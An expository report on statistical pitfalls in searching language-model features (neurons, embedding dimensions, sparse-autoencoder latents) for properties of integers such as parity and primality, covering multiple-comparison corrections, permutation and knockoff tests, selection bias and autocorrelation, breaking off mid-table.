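# Searching Model Features for Mathematical Properties: Multiple Comparisons, Spurious Correlations and How to Validate a Match

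## What is searched for, and the two ways a match can mislead

Searching a model's features for mathematical properties is a technique in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A researcher feeds hundreds or thousands of integers to a network, records its internal values for each integer, and looks for a value that tracks a known property, such as whether the integer is even or prime, or how large its logarithm is. A match suggests that the network represents the property. Integers suit this work because a short program can compute the correct labels, so nobody has to annotate anything. But easy labeling also encourages very large searches, which turn up matches that are only weak evidence of what the network represents.

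*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) contains a typical search by eye. It reduces a transformer's learned vectors for number tokens to two dimensions, plots them, and colours the points by parity, primality, smallest prime factor and other number-theoretic quantities to see whether any colouring forms a pattern.

### How a number gets into a model

A language model reads tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how they split numerals. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu group model families by how they split numerals in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen read one digit at a time, while newer Llama versions and the latest open-source GPT models have a separate token for every number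 of one, two or three digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already had such tokens, as Singh and Strouse noted in *Tokenization counts* (2024).

347 is one token in Llama 3 and three tokens in Google's Gemma 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with whole-number tokens must learn to produce the full answer to 347 + 231 in one step, whereas Gemma 2 can produce it one digit at a time. For a search, the difference matters because a whole-number token has its own vector. With single-digit tokens, no vector represents 347 until the model has combined the three digits, and the researcher has to decide where to read it. Many studies avoid the problem by using only integers from 0 to 999. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, chose that range because every integer in it was a single token in the models they studied.

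Each token has an embedding, a vector of many numbers learned during training. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses e(n) for the embedding of the integer n. The embedding passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones. The values the layers output are called activations.

A researcher can get a single number from the model in several ways. The simplest is to take one coordinate of the embedding e(n), called an embedding dimension. Another is to take the activation of a neuron, which is the value that one unit inside a layer produces for a given input. A third is to project an activation vector h onto a direction, which is a fixed vector w. The projection w·h is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of h, with weights given by w.

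Mixtures are useful because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders also address this problem, and *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. A second network learns to rewrite each activation vector as a longer one with few active entries, and then to rebuild the original from it. The entries of the longer vector are called latents, and researchers hope that each latent responds to one concept.

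All of these give one number per input. Researchers commonly call this number a "feature", however they obtained it, though some authors, including Hussein and colleagues, use the word for the concept behind the number instead. A property is a label or value that mathematics assigns to each integer, such as whether it is prime, its remainder after division by 3, or its logarithm.

### The search as a table

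The search uses a table with a row for each of N integers and a column for each of m features. Each cell holds a feature's value for that integer. A property is one more column, which the search compares with each feature column to find the best match. Usually m is much larger than N. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 latents for one of Google's Gemma models, and Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists 131,072 for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B.

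A real column makes this concrete. In 2021 Ryskina and Knight, in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, trained embeddings on the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. They treated each sequence as a sentence and each integer as a word. Among the coordinates of the resulting vectors they found what they call an "evenness neuron" (strictly an embedding dimension), element 156, which is positive for even integers and negative for odd ones up to 50, with a few exceptions. Its first ten values are these:

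| Integer | Element 156 | Even? | Prime? |
|---:|---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 0.15 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.29 | yes | yes |
| 3 | −0.04 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.26 | yes | no |
| 5 | −0.08 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.38 | yes | no |
| 7 | −0.31 | no | yes |
| 8 | 0.39 | yes | no |
| 9 | −0.02 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.43 | yes | no |

One of the exceptions is the very first row, since 1 is odd and has a positive value.

The usual measure of agreement between two columns x and y is the correlation coefficient,

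$$r = \frac{\sum_n (x_n-\bar{x})(y_n-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (x_n-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_n (y_n-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the columns have no linear relation. For a yes/no property one writes yes as 1 and no as 0, and the formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0}{s}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here x̄₁ is the feature's average over the integers with the property, x̄₀ is its average over those without it, s is its standard deviation over all N integers (dividing by N), and q is the share of integers with the property. Element 156 averages 0.35 on the even integers and −0.06 on the odd ones, with s = 0.2345 and q = ½, so r = (0.41 / 0.2345) × 0.5 ≈ 0.87.

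That coefficient is an effect size, which measures how strong the agreement is. A p-value measures how often an agreement at least this strong would arise if there were nothing to find. To compute one, the researcher has to state what "nothing to find" means, and that statement is called the null. The simplest null here is that evenness has no bearing on the feature, so all 252 ways of assigning five "even" labels to the ten integers are equally likely. The even integers have the five highest values in the column, so only the actual assignment and the one that gives the "even" labels to the five lowest values reach a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

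The 0.8% probability applies only to a column chosen before looking at the data, so it is not the probability that this match is a fluke. Ryskina and Knight's vectors have at least 156 elements to choose from. If 156 columns were pure noise, we would expect about 1.2 of them (156 × 2/252) to separate these ten integers just as cleanly. The first ten rows alone are therefore poor evidence that element 156 has anything to do with evenness. The pattern's continuation to 50 is better evidence.

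### Chance matches and confounded matches

The same feature can also be compared with the prime labels in the last column of the table. It averages −0.035 on the four primes and 0.265 on the other six integers, with a correlation of r ≈ −0.63. Of the 210 ways to assign four "prime" labels to the ten integers, 13 produce a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so p ≈ 0.06. Without careful checking, the feature might be reported as a weak detector of non-primes.

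More than half of this correlation probably comes from evenness. Three of the four primes up to 10 are odd, so evenness and primality correlate at −0.41. A feature that followed evenness as closely as element 156 does, and had no other link to primality, would on average correlate with primality at 0.87 × (−0.41) ≈ −0.36. The rest of the correlation, from −0.36 to −0.63, may well be luck. If we reshuffle the "prime" labels separately among the odd and the even integers, so that evenness cannot contribute, 6 of the 50 possible arrangements put the primes' average at least as far from its expected value as the true labels do. Both errors that a search has to guard against, confounding and chance, therefore probably contribute to the −0.63.

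A chance match is an agreement that holds only for the integers the researcher tested. When the feature and property are unrelated and the rows are independent, the correlation r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N−1), which is 0.33 for ten integers, 0.10 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. With enough columns, some correlations will still be far from zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on an untrained network. (The title recalls a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found "emotional" regions in a dead fish.) The experiment runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and correlates components of its activations with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Some components reach p < 0.05 without correction for the number of comparisons, although according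 to the paper they would probably not survive one. Testing on fresh data also exposes such matches, because a chance match on one set of integers gives no reason to expect a match on another. Ryskina and Knight used this safeguard for their classifiers, which they trained on the integers 1–1000 and tested on 1001–2000.

In a confounded match, the feature and the property agree because both are related to a third quantity, the confounder. For example, evenness is related to both element 156 and primality. Testing on new integers does not remove this kind of match, since every prime above 2 is odd.

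More data therefore helps rule out a chance match, but it makes a confounded match look more certain. If a confounder produces a correlation of 0.2, the correlation stays near 0.2 as more integers are tested, while the range of correlations expected by chance shrinks. With ten integers the p-value is about 0.6, with a hundred it is just under 0.05, and with a thousand it is below one in a billion. The null hypothesis that the two columns are unrelated really is false, but that doesn't show that the network represents the property, because a confounder also makes the columns related.

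A match can mislead even if it recurs in a second model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the pattern of similarities among number tokens agreed more closely than the pattern among randomly chosen tokens. This agreement is hard to explain by chance, but it could come from similar training text. Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings from many kinds of model share a repeating pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and that the same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. A feature that depends on how common a number is could therefore recur in models trained on similar text and be mistaken for evidence that they have all learned arithmetic.

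A number's size and spelling are also hard to separate. Marjieh and colleagues asked six language models how similar pairs of integers between 0 and 999 are, and tried to predict the answers from two distances. One was based on the logarithms of the numbers, and the other on how many digits one must change to turn one numeral into the other. On average, the logarithmic distance alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the answers, the digit distance alone for about 21%, and the two together for 73%. Uncorrelated distances would together have accounted for 82%, so these two overlap. For example, 341 and 342 are close in size and also share two digits. A feature that follows one distance will therefore tend to correlate somewhat with the other.

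In this report, a feature "tracks" a property if it follows the property even when the researcher holds fixed or reverses the other properties that usually accompany it. The weaker claim is that a feature "co-varies" with a property, meaning only that the two agree on the numbers tested. Element 156 co-varies with primality on the integers from 1 to 10, but those ten values don't justify the stronger claim that it tracks primality.

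### What a "prime" label describes

Instead of using the table, someone who wants a prime detector could search a catalogue for a latent with "prime" in its label, but these labels vary in quality. Most are written by another language model. In the common procedure that Hussein and colleagues describe, researchers collect texts on which the latent is active and ask the labelling model what they have in common. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compares two ways of generating labels and finds that both score close to chance on its benchmarks, but this result doesn't show whether the labels or the benchmarks are at fault.

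A search can match a latent whose label is accurate but unrelated to the mathematical property. Neuronpedia labels one latent in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, "mentions of the word 'Prime' in the text". According to the site, the tokens this latent makes more likely include "Minister", "Directive" and "Narendra", which have nothing to do with prime numbers. Similarly, a search for parity can match a latent in Gemma-2B that Neuronpedia labels "occurrences of the word 'even' in various contexts".

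Labels that sound mathematical need just as much care. One latent in Llama 3.3 70B has the label "prime numbers greater than 1" on Neuronpedia, and the tokens it promotes include "prime", "primes", "composite" and "itself". Textbooks use these words to define primes, so the latent may be active whenever a text discusses primes, including in a passage explaining why 91 is not prime. Neither the label nor the promoted tokens show whether the latent's activation differs between 97, which is prime, and 91, which is 7 × 13.

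Another latent, in Gemma-2-27B, has two labels on Neuronpedia from different labelling models. One is "prime number or factor questions", and the other describes a general detector of numeric digits. The latent promotes "yes", "no", "not" and words for "no" in other languages, which would fit yes-or-no questions at least as well as primes. A latent in Gemma-2-2B, which Neuronpedia labels as being about prime and composite numbers, mostly promotes the word "numbers". It is active on about eight tokens per thousand in general text, far more than one would expect from talk about primes.

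Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a faithful description should cover both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the model's output. Such a description would reveal the problem with the GPT-2 latent, but it would not be enough for the Llama latent, because a latent that tracks talk about primes can promote the same words as one that tracks whether a particular number is prime. To tell these apart, a researcher has to run prime and non-prime numerals through the model and record the latent's value for each.

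## Counting the comparisons and correcting for them

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each layer has 3,072 neurons in its MLP, the block that processes each token's vector separately. Searching all of them for a prime detector means comparing 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons with the prime labels. If none of these neurons were related to primality, about 5% of them, or 1,843, would still reach p < 0.05 by chance. Judging the best match therefore requires knowing how many neurons were compared.

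### How many tests a search makes

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that m tests at level α produce m × α false positives on average if there is nothing to find. Correlations between the tests do not change this average, but they change the spread around it. If the neurons were independent, the count would rarely differ from 1,843 by more than a hundred. But neurons in one network often respond alike, so they tend to pass or fail together, and one set of integers may produce far more chance matches than another.

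The probability of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, put it at 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92 for 50 independent tests at the 5% significance level. They also simulated data in which two inputs mattered and up to 998 others were noise, trained a model on it, and tested the importance of every input. As they added noise inputs, the number that looked important grew considerably without a correction but only modestly with one. The corrected tests still found both real inputs every time.

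The figure of 36,864 is usually too low, because researchers make choices that they don't count. Suppose someone tries three ranges of numbers, two transformations of the activation (raw and logarithmic) and four versions of the property (prime, odd prime, prime power, no divisor below 10), and reports the best result. They have run 36,864 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 884,736 tests. Picking a layer after seeing the results adds to the count, and so does picking a period because it has the highest peak in a spectrum. The tests can't be counted when a person looks for patterns in coloured plots like those in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, because nobody knows how many patterns that person would have accepted.

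The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of tests. For 36,864 tests a p-value has to be below 0.05/36,864 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. To see what this demands of a correlation r over N integers, we can convert r into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-r^2}},$$

which has a known distribution (Student's t with N − 2 degrees of freedom) if the feature's values are roughly normal and the integers count as independent observations. The table gives the smallest |r| that passes. For the last column, the search also tries 336,000 sequences from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as properties, which makes about 12 billion tests.

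| Integers | One feature, one property | 36,864 features, one property | 36,864 features, 336,000 properties |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The number of integers matters much more than the number of tests. With 1,000 integers, multiplying the tests by 336,000 only raises the required correlation from 0.15 to 0.22. For large N, the required correlation is close to z/√N, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability α/m. Because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so fast, z only grows from 4.8 to 6.9. Roughly doubling the number of integers offsets that increase.

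Counting extra comparisons therefore raises the threshold only slightly. With 100 integers, the 884,736 tests above raise it from 0.46 to 0.51, so a researcher who is unsure whether a choice counts as a comparison may as well include it.

For yes/no properties, 20 integers are not enough. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of 20 integers "even", so a feature that separates the two groups perfectly still has an exact p-value of 2/184,756 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is eight times the corrected threshold, so a search of GPT-2 Small over the integers from 1 to 20 cannot find a significant parity neuron.

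A pattern found in small integers may also fail for larger ones, and no correction for multiple comparisons fixes this. Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns, mostly from number theory and discrete mathematics, that seem to hold in the first few cases and then break down. He attributed this to the strong law of small numbers, which MathWorld's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* quotes as "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." One of his examples is a polynomial whose values begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, like the powers of 2, but continue with 31.

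In a feature search, the law means that different properties can have the same column. According to MathWorld's *Small Number*, every number below 10 except 6 is a prime power (counting 1 as one). Slides by James Mahoney list the deficient numbers, whose proper divisors add up to less than the number itself, and these also include every number below 10 except 6. On the integers from 1 to 9, a feature that matches one property therefore matches the other with the same p-value. The columns first differ at 10, which is deficient but not a prime power. Zeilberger (2016), in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law*, argues that mathematicians should not overstate such warnings. In this case, a program can easily fix the problem by extending the list of integers until the two properties differ often.

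### What the corrections guarantee

Corrections differ in the kind of error they limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, with the share counted as zero when nothing is reported. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* because they thought controlling the family-wise rate had drawbacks. The two rates are equal if every null hypothesis is true, because any discovery is then false and the share is either 0 or 1. Otherwise the false discovery rate is smaller, so a procedure that limits only this rate can yield more discoveries.

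Suppose a small search over ten features produces the p-values in the next table, sorted from smallest to largest. Seven of them are below 0.05. The other columns show the thresholds that four procedures set at that level.

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
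| 3 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with α/m, here 0.005, and three pass. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the expected number of false discoveries is at most m × α/m = α, and the probability of at least one false discovery cannot exceed the expected number.

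Holm's procedure starts at the smallest p-value, compares the k-th with α/(m − k + 1), and stops at the first failure. Here it stops at the fourth p-value, 0.009, which is above 0.0071, so three features pass again. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, under any dependence between the tests. Suppose m₀ of the nulls are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false discovery therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which happens with probability at most α. Holm finds everything Bonferroni does, but few more features in a large search, because the threshold rises so slowly. After a hundred discoveries among 36,864 neurons, it has risen by 0.3%.

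Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. In the example, k is 6. If we accept every p-value up to some cut-off, the expected number of false discoveries is at most m times the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.021 therefore gives at most 0.21 expected false discoveries among six accepted features, or 3.5%. Raising it to 0.04 gives up to 0.4 among seven, or 5.7%, which is above the limit α.

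This correction is more lenient when more neurons stand out. If only one does, the p-value threshold is the same as under Bonferroni. With a hundred, the threshold is a hundred times higher, which lowers the required correlation at 1,000 integers from 0.15 to 0.12.

Unlike the Bonferroni and Holm guarantees, the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee depends on how the tests are related. The original proof covers independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to tests that satisfy a condition called positive regression dependency. Roughly, a high p-value for a true null must never make low p-values elsewhere more likely. The extended result also covers discrete test statistics, such as those from exact tests on a handful of integers (lecture notes, *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*).

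To allow for any dependence between the tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, and three features pass. For 36,864 tests it is 11.1, so the first threshold is about eleven times stricter than Bonferroni's. The procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni's only when it yields 12 or more discoveries, so it is a poor choice for a search expected to find only a few good neurons.

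Neurons can be positively or negatively correlated, and researchers usually accept a match of either sign, so positive regression dependency is not a safe assumption. Statisticians long believed that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would control the false discovery rate even so in two-sided tests on correlated normal variables. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) still described this as supported by simulations but unproven. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) then gave a counterexample, which GPT-5.6 Pro found and Dobriban checked. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a hidden factor moves the test statistics of the true nulls and the real effects in opposite directions. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% once there are enough tests.

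That excess is tiny, but larger ones exist. Lei (2026) proved in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 6.3% at a nominal 5%, and at least 12.1% at a nominal 10%. The ratio of the worst-case rate to the nominal rate grows without limit as the nominal rate shrinks. For a first screening of neurons, an excess of the size shown at 5% or 10% would not matter much.

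A bigger practical problem is that the false discovery rate is an average over repeated searches, but a researcher runs only one. In Dobriban's model, the share of false discoveries is modest for ordinary values of the hidden factor but can be much larger for unusual ones. So if the neurons on a list are closely related, considerably more than 5% of them may be false discoveries even when the nominal rate is 5%.

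Pooling properties can also make the overall false discovery rate misleading. Suppose a search tests every neuron for both magnitude and primality, and reports 1,000 true matches to magnitude and 50 false matches to primality. Fewer than 5% of the reported matches are false, yet every reported prime detector is false. Scott, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *False discovery rate regression*, raised this objection to pooled analyses when they looked for pairs of neurons that fire together in a monkey's visual cortex. They let the prior probability of a real effect depend on facts about each pair, such as the distance between the neurons, and detected about 50% more pairs than a standard analysis. The simplest safeguard for number properties is to correct the matches for each property separately, then account for having tested several properties.

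The right procedure depends on how the list of matches will be used. Someone looking for candidates for further experiments can tolerate 5% or 10% of the matches being false, so Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure suits them. Claiming that one particular neuron tracks primality requires control of the family-wise error rate, as do analyses that build on the matches that remain after correction. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tested whether suppressing some neurons changes others, and assembled the links that passed a Bonferroni correction into larger structures. In his sensitivity checks, the correction only occasionally removed links, but each removal considerably affected the structures that depended on that link.

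### Shuffling the labels

All the procedures so far take p-values as given. A permutation test computes them by rearranging the labels, as in the example of element 156. When there are too many arrangements to list, it uses random shuffles instead. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). To reach 0.05/36,864, each neuron needs at least 737,279 shuffles, and with that number a neuron passes only if no shuffle does as well as the true labels.

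Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, faced a similar limit. They compared each cluster of neurons with only 19 random groups of the same size, so no single cluster could rank better than first out of 20. They pooled the ranks of all the clusters in each network into one p-value, then applied Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to those p-values. This can show that a network's clusters are unusual as a whole, but not which ones are.

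The maximum-statistic test avoids the limit and still picks out individual neurons:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and correlate the shuffled labels with all 36,864 neurons.
2. Record only the largest absolute correlation.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times.
4. Accept every neuron whose correlation with the true labels exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

A thousand shuffles are enough because the test only has to locate the top 5% of one distribution. The method controls the family-wise error rate however the neurons depend on each other, because shuffling the labels preserves the correlations among the neurons' values. But it assumes that every order of the labels is equally likely under the null, which fails when neighbouring integers have similar values. The test needs the full table of features, so it can't be applied to the ten p-values above.

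The test gains little over Bonferroni even when many neurons are near-copies of each other. If the 36,864 neurons behaved like 5,000 independent ones, the required correlation at 1,000 integers would fall only from 0.15 to 0.14. The test's greater advantage is that it does not assume normally distributed values, and sparse-autoencoder latents are far from normal.

A latent might be active on only one integer between 1 and 1,000, such as 343, which is 7³. With ten perfect cubes in this range, its correlation with "is a cube" is 0.31, about twice what Bonferroni requires, and the t formula gives a p-value below 10⁻²³. But a latent active on one random integer has a 1% chance of matching a cube, so a thousand such latents would include about ten apparent cube detectors. The maximum-statistic test would reject the match because shuffled labels would often produce the same correlation. However,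 these latents also raise the test's threshold for all the others, so it makes sense to exclude latents that are active on only a few integers before looking at any labels.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder latents

The knockoff method uses fake features instead of shuffled labels. Enkhbayar (2025) applied it in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on one of its layers. The property was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences.

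For each latent, the method generates a knockoff, a random column that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original but no link of its own to the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The score of latent j is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a latent adds nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −τ therefore estimates how many false discoveries lie above τ. The procedure chooses the smallest τ for which

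$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q,$$

where q is the desired false discovery rate. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained τ = 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

Unlike in a correlation test, a latent here counts as null if it carries no information about the label beyond what the other 511 latents carry. Usefully, a latent that matches primality only because it follows parity is null as long as other latents in the table capture parity fully. But if two latents are near-copies and both track primality, neither adds much to the other, and the method may drop both even though both matches are real.

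The guarantee also holds only to the extent that the knockoffs match the distribution of the real latents. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution fitted to the latents' covariances, but actual latents are often exactly zero. One passage of the paper claims control of the false discovery rate without assuming normality, while the abstract describes the normal distribution as a stand-in for the real one. The paper reports a single random seed, so it's unclear how much the list of 129 would change with another draw of knockoffs.

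Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real signal and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a latent with real signal can miss the threshold if its effect is weak or another latent shares it. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, but null latents produce negative scores by chance, and the method uses those scores to estimate its errors.

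The method needs more observations than features, so applying it to 1,000 integers would allow fewer than 1,000 latents. Selecting those latents by average activation would also tend to discard a latent that is active only on primes.

### The grandmother-cell test

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a search for grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that respond to only one concept, in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Knauer and Rodner used hospital emergency records, treated diagnostic codes as the concepts, and tested every pair of a neuron and a concept. TabPFN has 12 layers with 192 values each, or 2,304 neurons.

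For each pair of a neuron and a code, the test computes the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the code is present. The surprisal is −log of the fraction of neurons whose mutual information with that code is at least as high. The selectivity is the share of the neuron's total surprisal, over all C codes, that comes from this code. If there is no real association, a selectivity of s or more has probability (1 − s)^(C−1). The test takes the smaller of the two p-values and multiplies it by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons. This is a Bonferroni correction for testing two measures on every pair.

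On each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner reported the pair that best combined the two measures:

| Task | Code | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transfer to intensive care | congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalization | transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

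The correction does not count the four tasks, but the two significant results would remain significant if their p-values were also multiplied by four. The surprisal contributes nothing to these results because it depends only on a neuron's rank. The best of N neurons always has a p-value of 1/N, even in pure noise, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is never below 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

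The selectivity formula assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent, and the paper notes that the hierarchy of diagnostic codes violates this assumption. Properties of integers would violate it more severely. A neuron that matches "divisible by 4" will also match "even", and its selectivity for either one falls as the researcher adds related properties to the list. The test is not suited to arithmetic without a null that accounts for these relations.

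### Why the winner's correlation is too large

A correction helps determine whether the best match is better than chance, but it doesn't change the reported correlation, which is usually too high because the search selects partly for true correlation and partly for luck on the integers tested. If all 36,864 neurons have zero true correlation with the property, the best of them will typically still reach |r| ≈ 0.41 on 100 integers.

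Selection also inflates the correlations of real matches. If a neuron with a true correlation of 0.30 is tested on 100 integers, its measured correlation must reach 0.46 to survive Bonferroni, which happens about 3% of the time. When it does survive, its measured correlation averages about 0.49, so it appears to explain 24% of the variation (0.49 squared) when it actually explains 9% (0.30 squared). Stricter corrections make the inflation worse, because the neuron needs a larger chance error to pass. Testing on more integers reduces the inflation. With 1,000 integers, the same neuron nearly always passes, and its measured correlation is close to the true one.

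Neuroscience has had the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2009 critique by Vul and colleagues of brain-imaging studies whose non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

The remedy is to measure the best match again on integers that were not used in the search. Molnar and colleagues illustrate why fresh data matters with a model trained to predict a random target from 20 unrelated inputs. The model relied on several of the inputs, but none of them improved its predictions on test data.

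Before the second measurement, the researcher has to fix the neuron, the sign of the correlation, any transformation and the exact definition of the property. This leaves one test, and with 100 fresh integers a correlation of 0.20 is enough for significance. If 20 candidates go forward, the researcher corrects for 20 tests instead of 36,864. Using fresh integers also deals with the choices nobody counted, because the researcher could not have fitted those choices to integers not yet used.

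Researchers should report the second correlation whatever its value, because publishing it only when it is large would inflate it again. They should also report a confidence interval. A correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.47 on 100 fresh integers, and 0.24 to 0.36 on 1,000. Both intervals assume that the integers are independent observations.

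## Neighbouring numbers are not independent evidence

All the thresholds so far assume that 1,000 integers give 1,000 independent observations, which is false for a feature that changes slowly along the number line. If a neuron is highly active on 500, it is probably highly active on 501, so the second value adds little evidence. Two unrelated slow curves over the integers from 1 to 1,000 often correlate strongly, because each has only a few large rises and falls, which can easily line up by chance.

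### Slow variation in number features

Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, studied a six-layer language model that has a single token for every integer from 0 to 361. Teplica analysed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first ten components all showed patterns with a period of 10 on top of much slower variation. In about a third of the neurons that mattered most for counting, the variation was mainly slow. One of these neurons was active mostly on numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140.

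Larger models show similar regularity. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined the embeddings of 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. In most of them, the principal components look like waves, and a few frequencies account for much of the variation. OLMo 2 32B is the exception, so it's worth measuring smoothness in each model before assuming it.

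The usual measure of dependence between neighbours is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between a column and the same column shifted down one row. It is near 0 if neighbouring integers have unrelated values and near 1 if the values change slowly from one integer to the next.

### The effective sample size

For long series, the chance correlation r between an unrelated feature x and property y has a variance of approximately

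$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\Big),$$

where ρ(k) is the autocorrelation between integers k apart. If either column has no autocorrelation, the sum vanishes and the variance is the familiar 1/N. If both have it, the variance grows.

The simplest smooth model is a first-order autocorrelated series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. With lag-one autocorrelations a and b, the product ρ_x(k)ρ_y(k) is (ab)^k, and the sum is a geometric series equal to ab/(1 − ab). The variance is then the same as for

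$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent observations. This is the effective sample size. For 1,000 integers and a = b = 0.99, it is 1,000 × 0.0199/1.9801, or about 10. The next table gives the smallest |r| that is significant at the 5% level for one feature and one property.

| a = b | Effective sample size | Required correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
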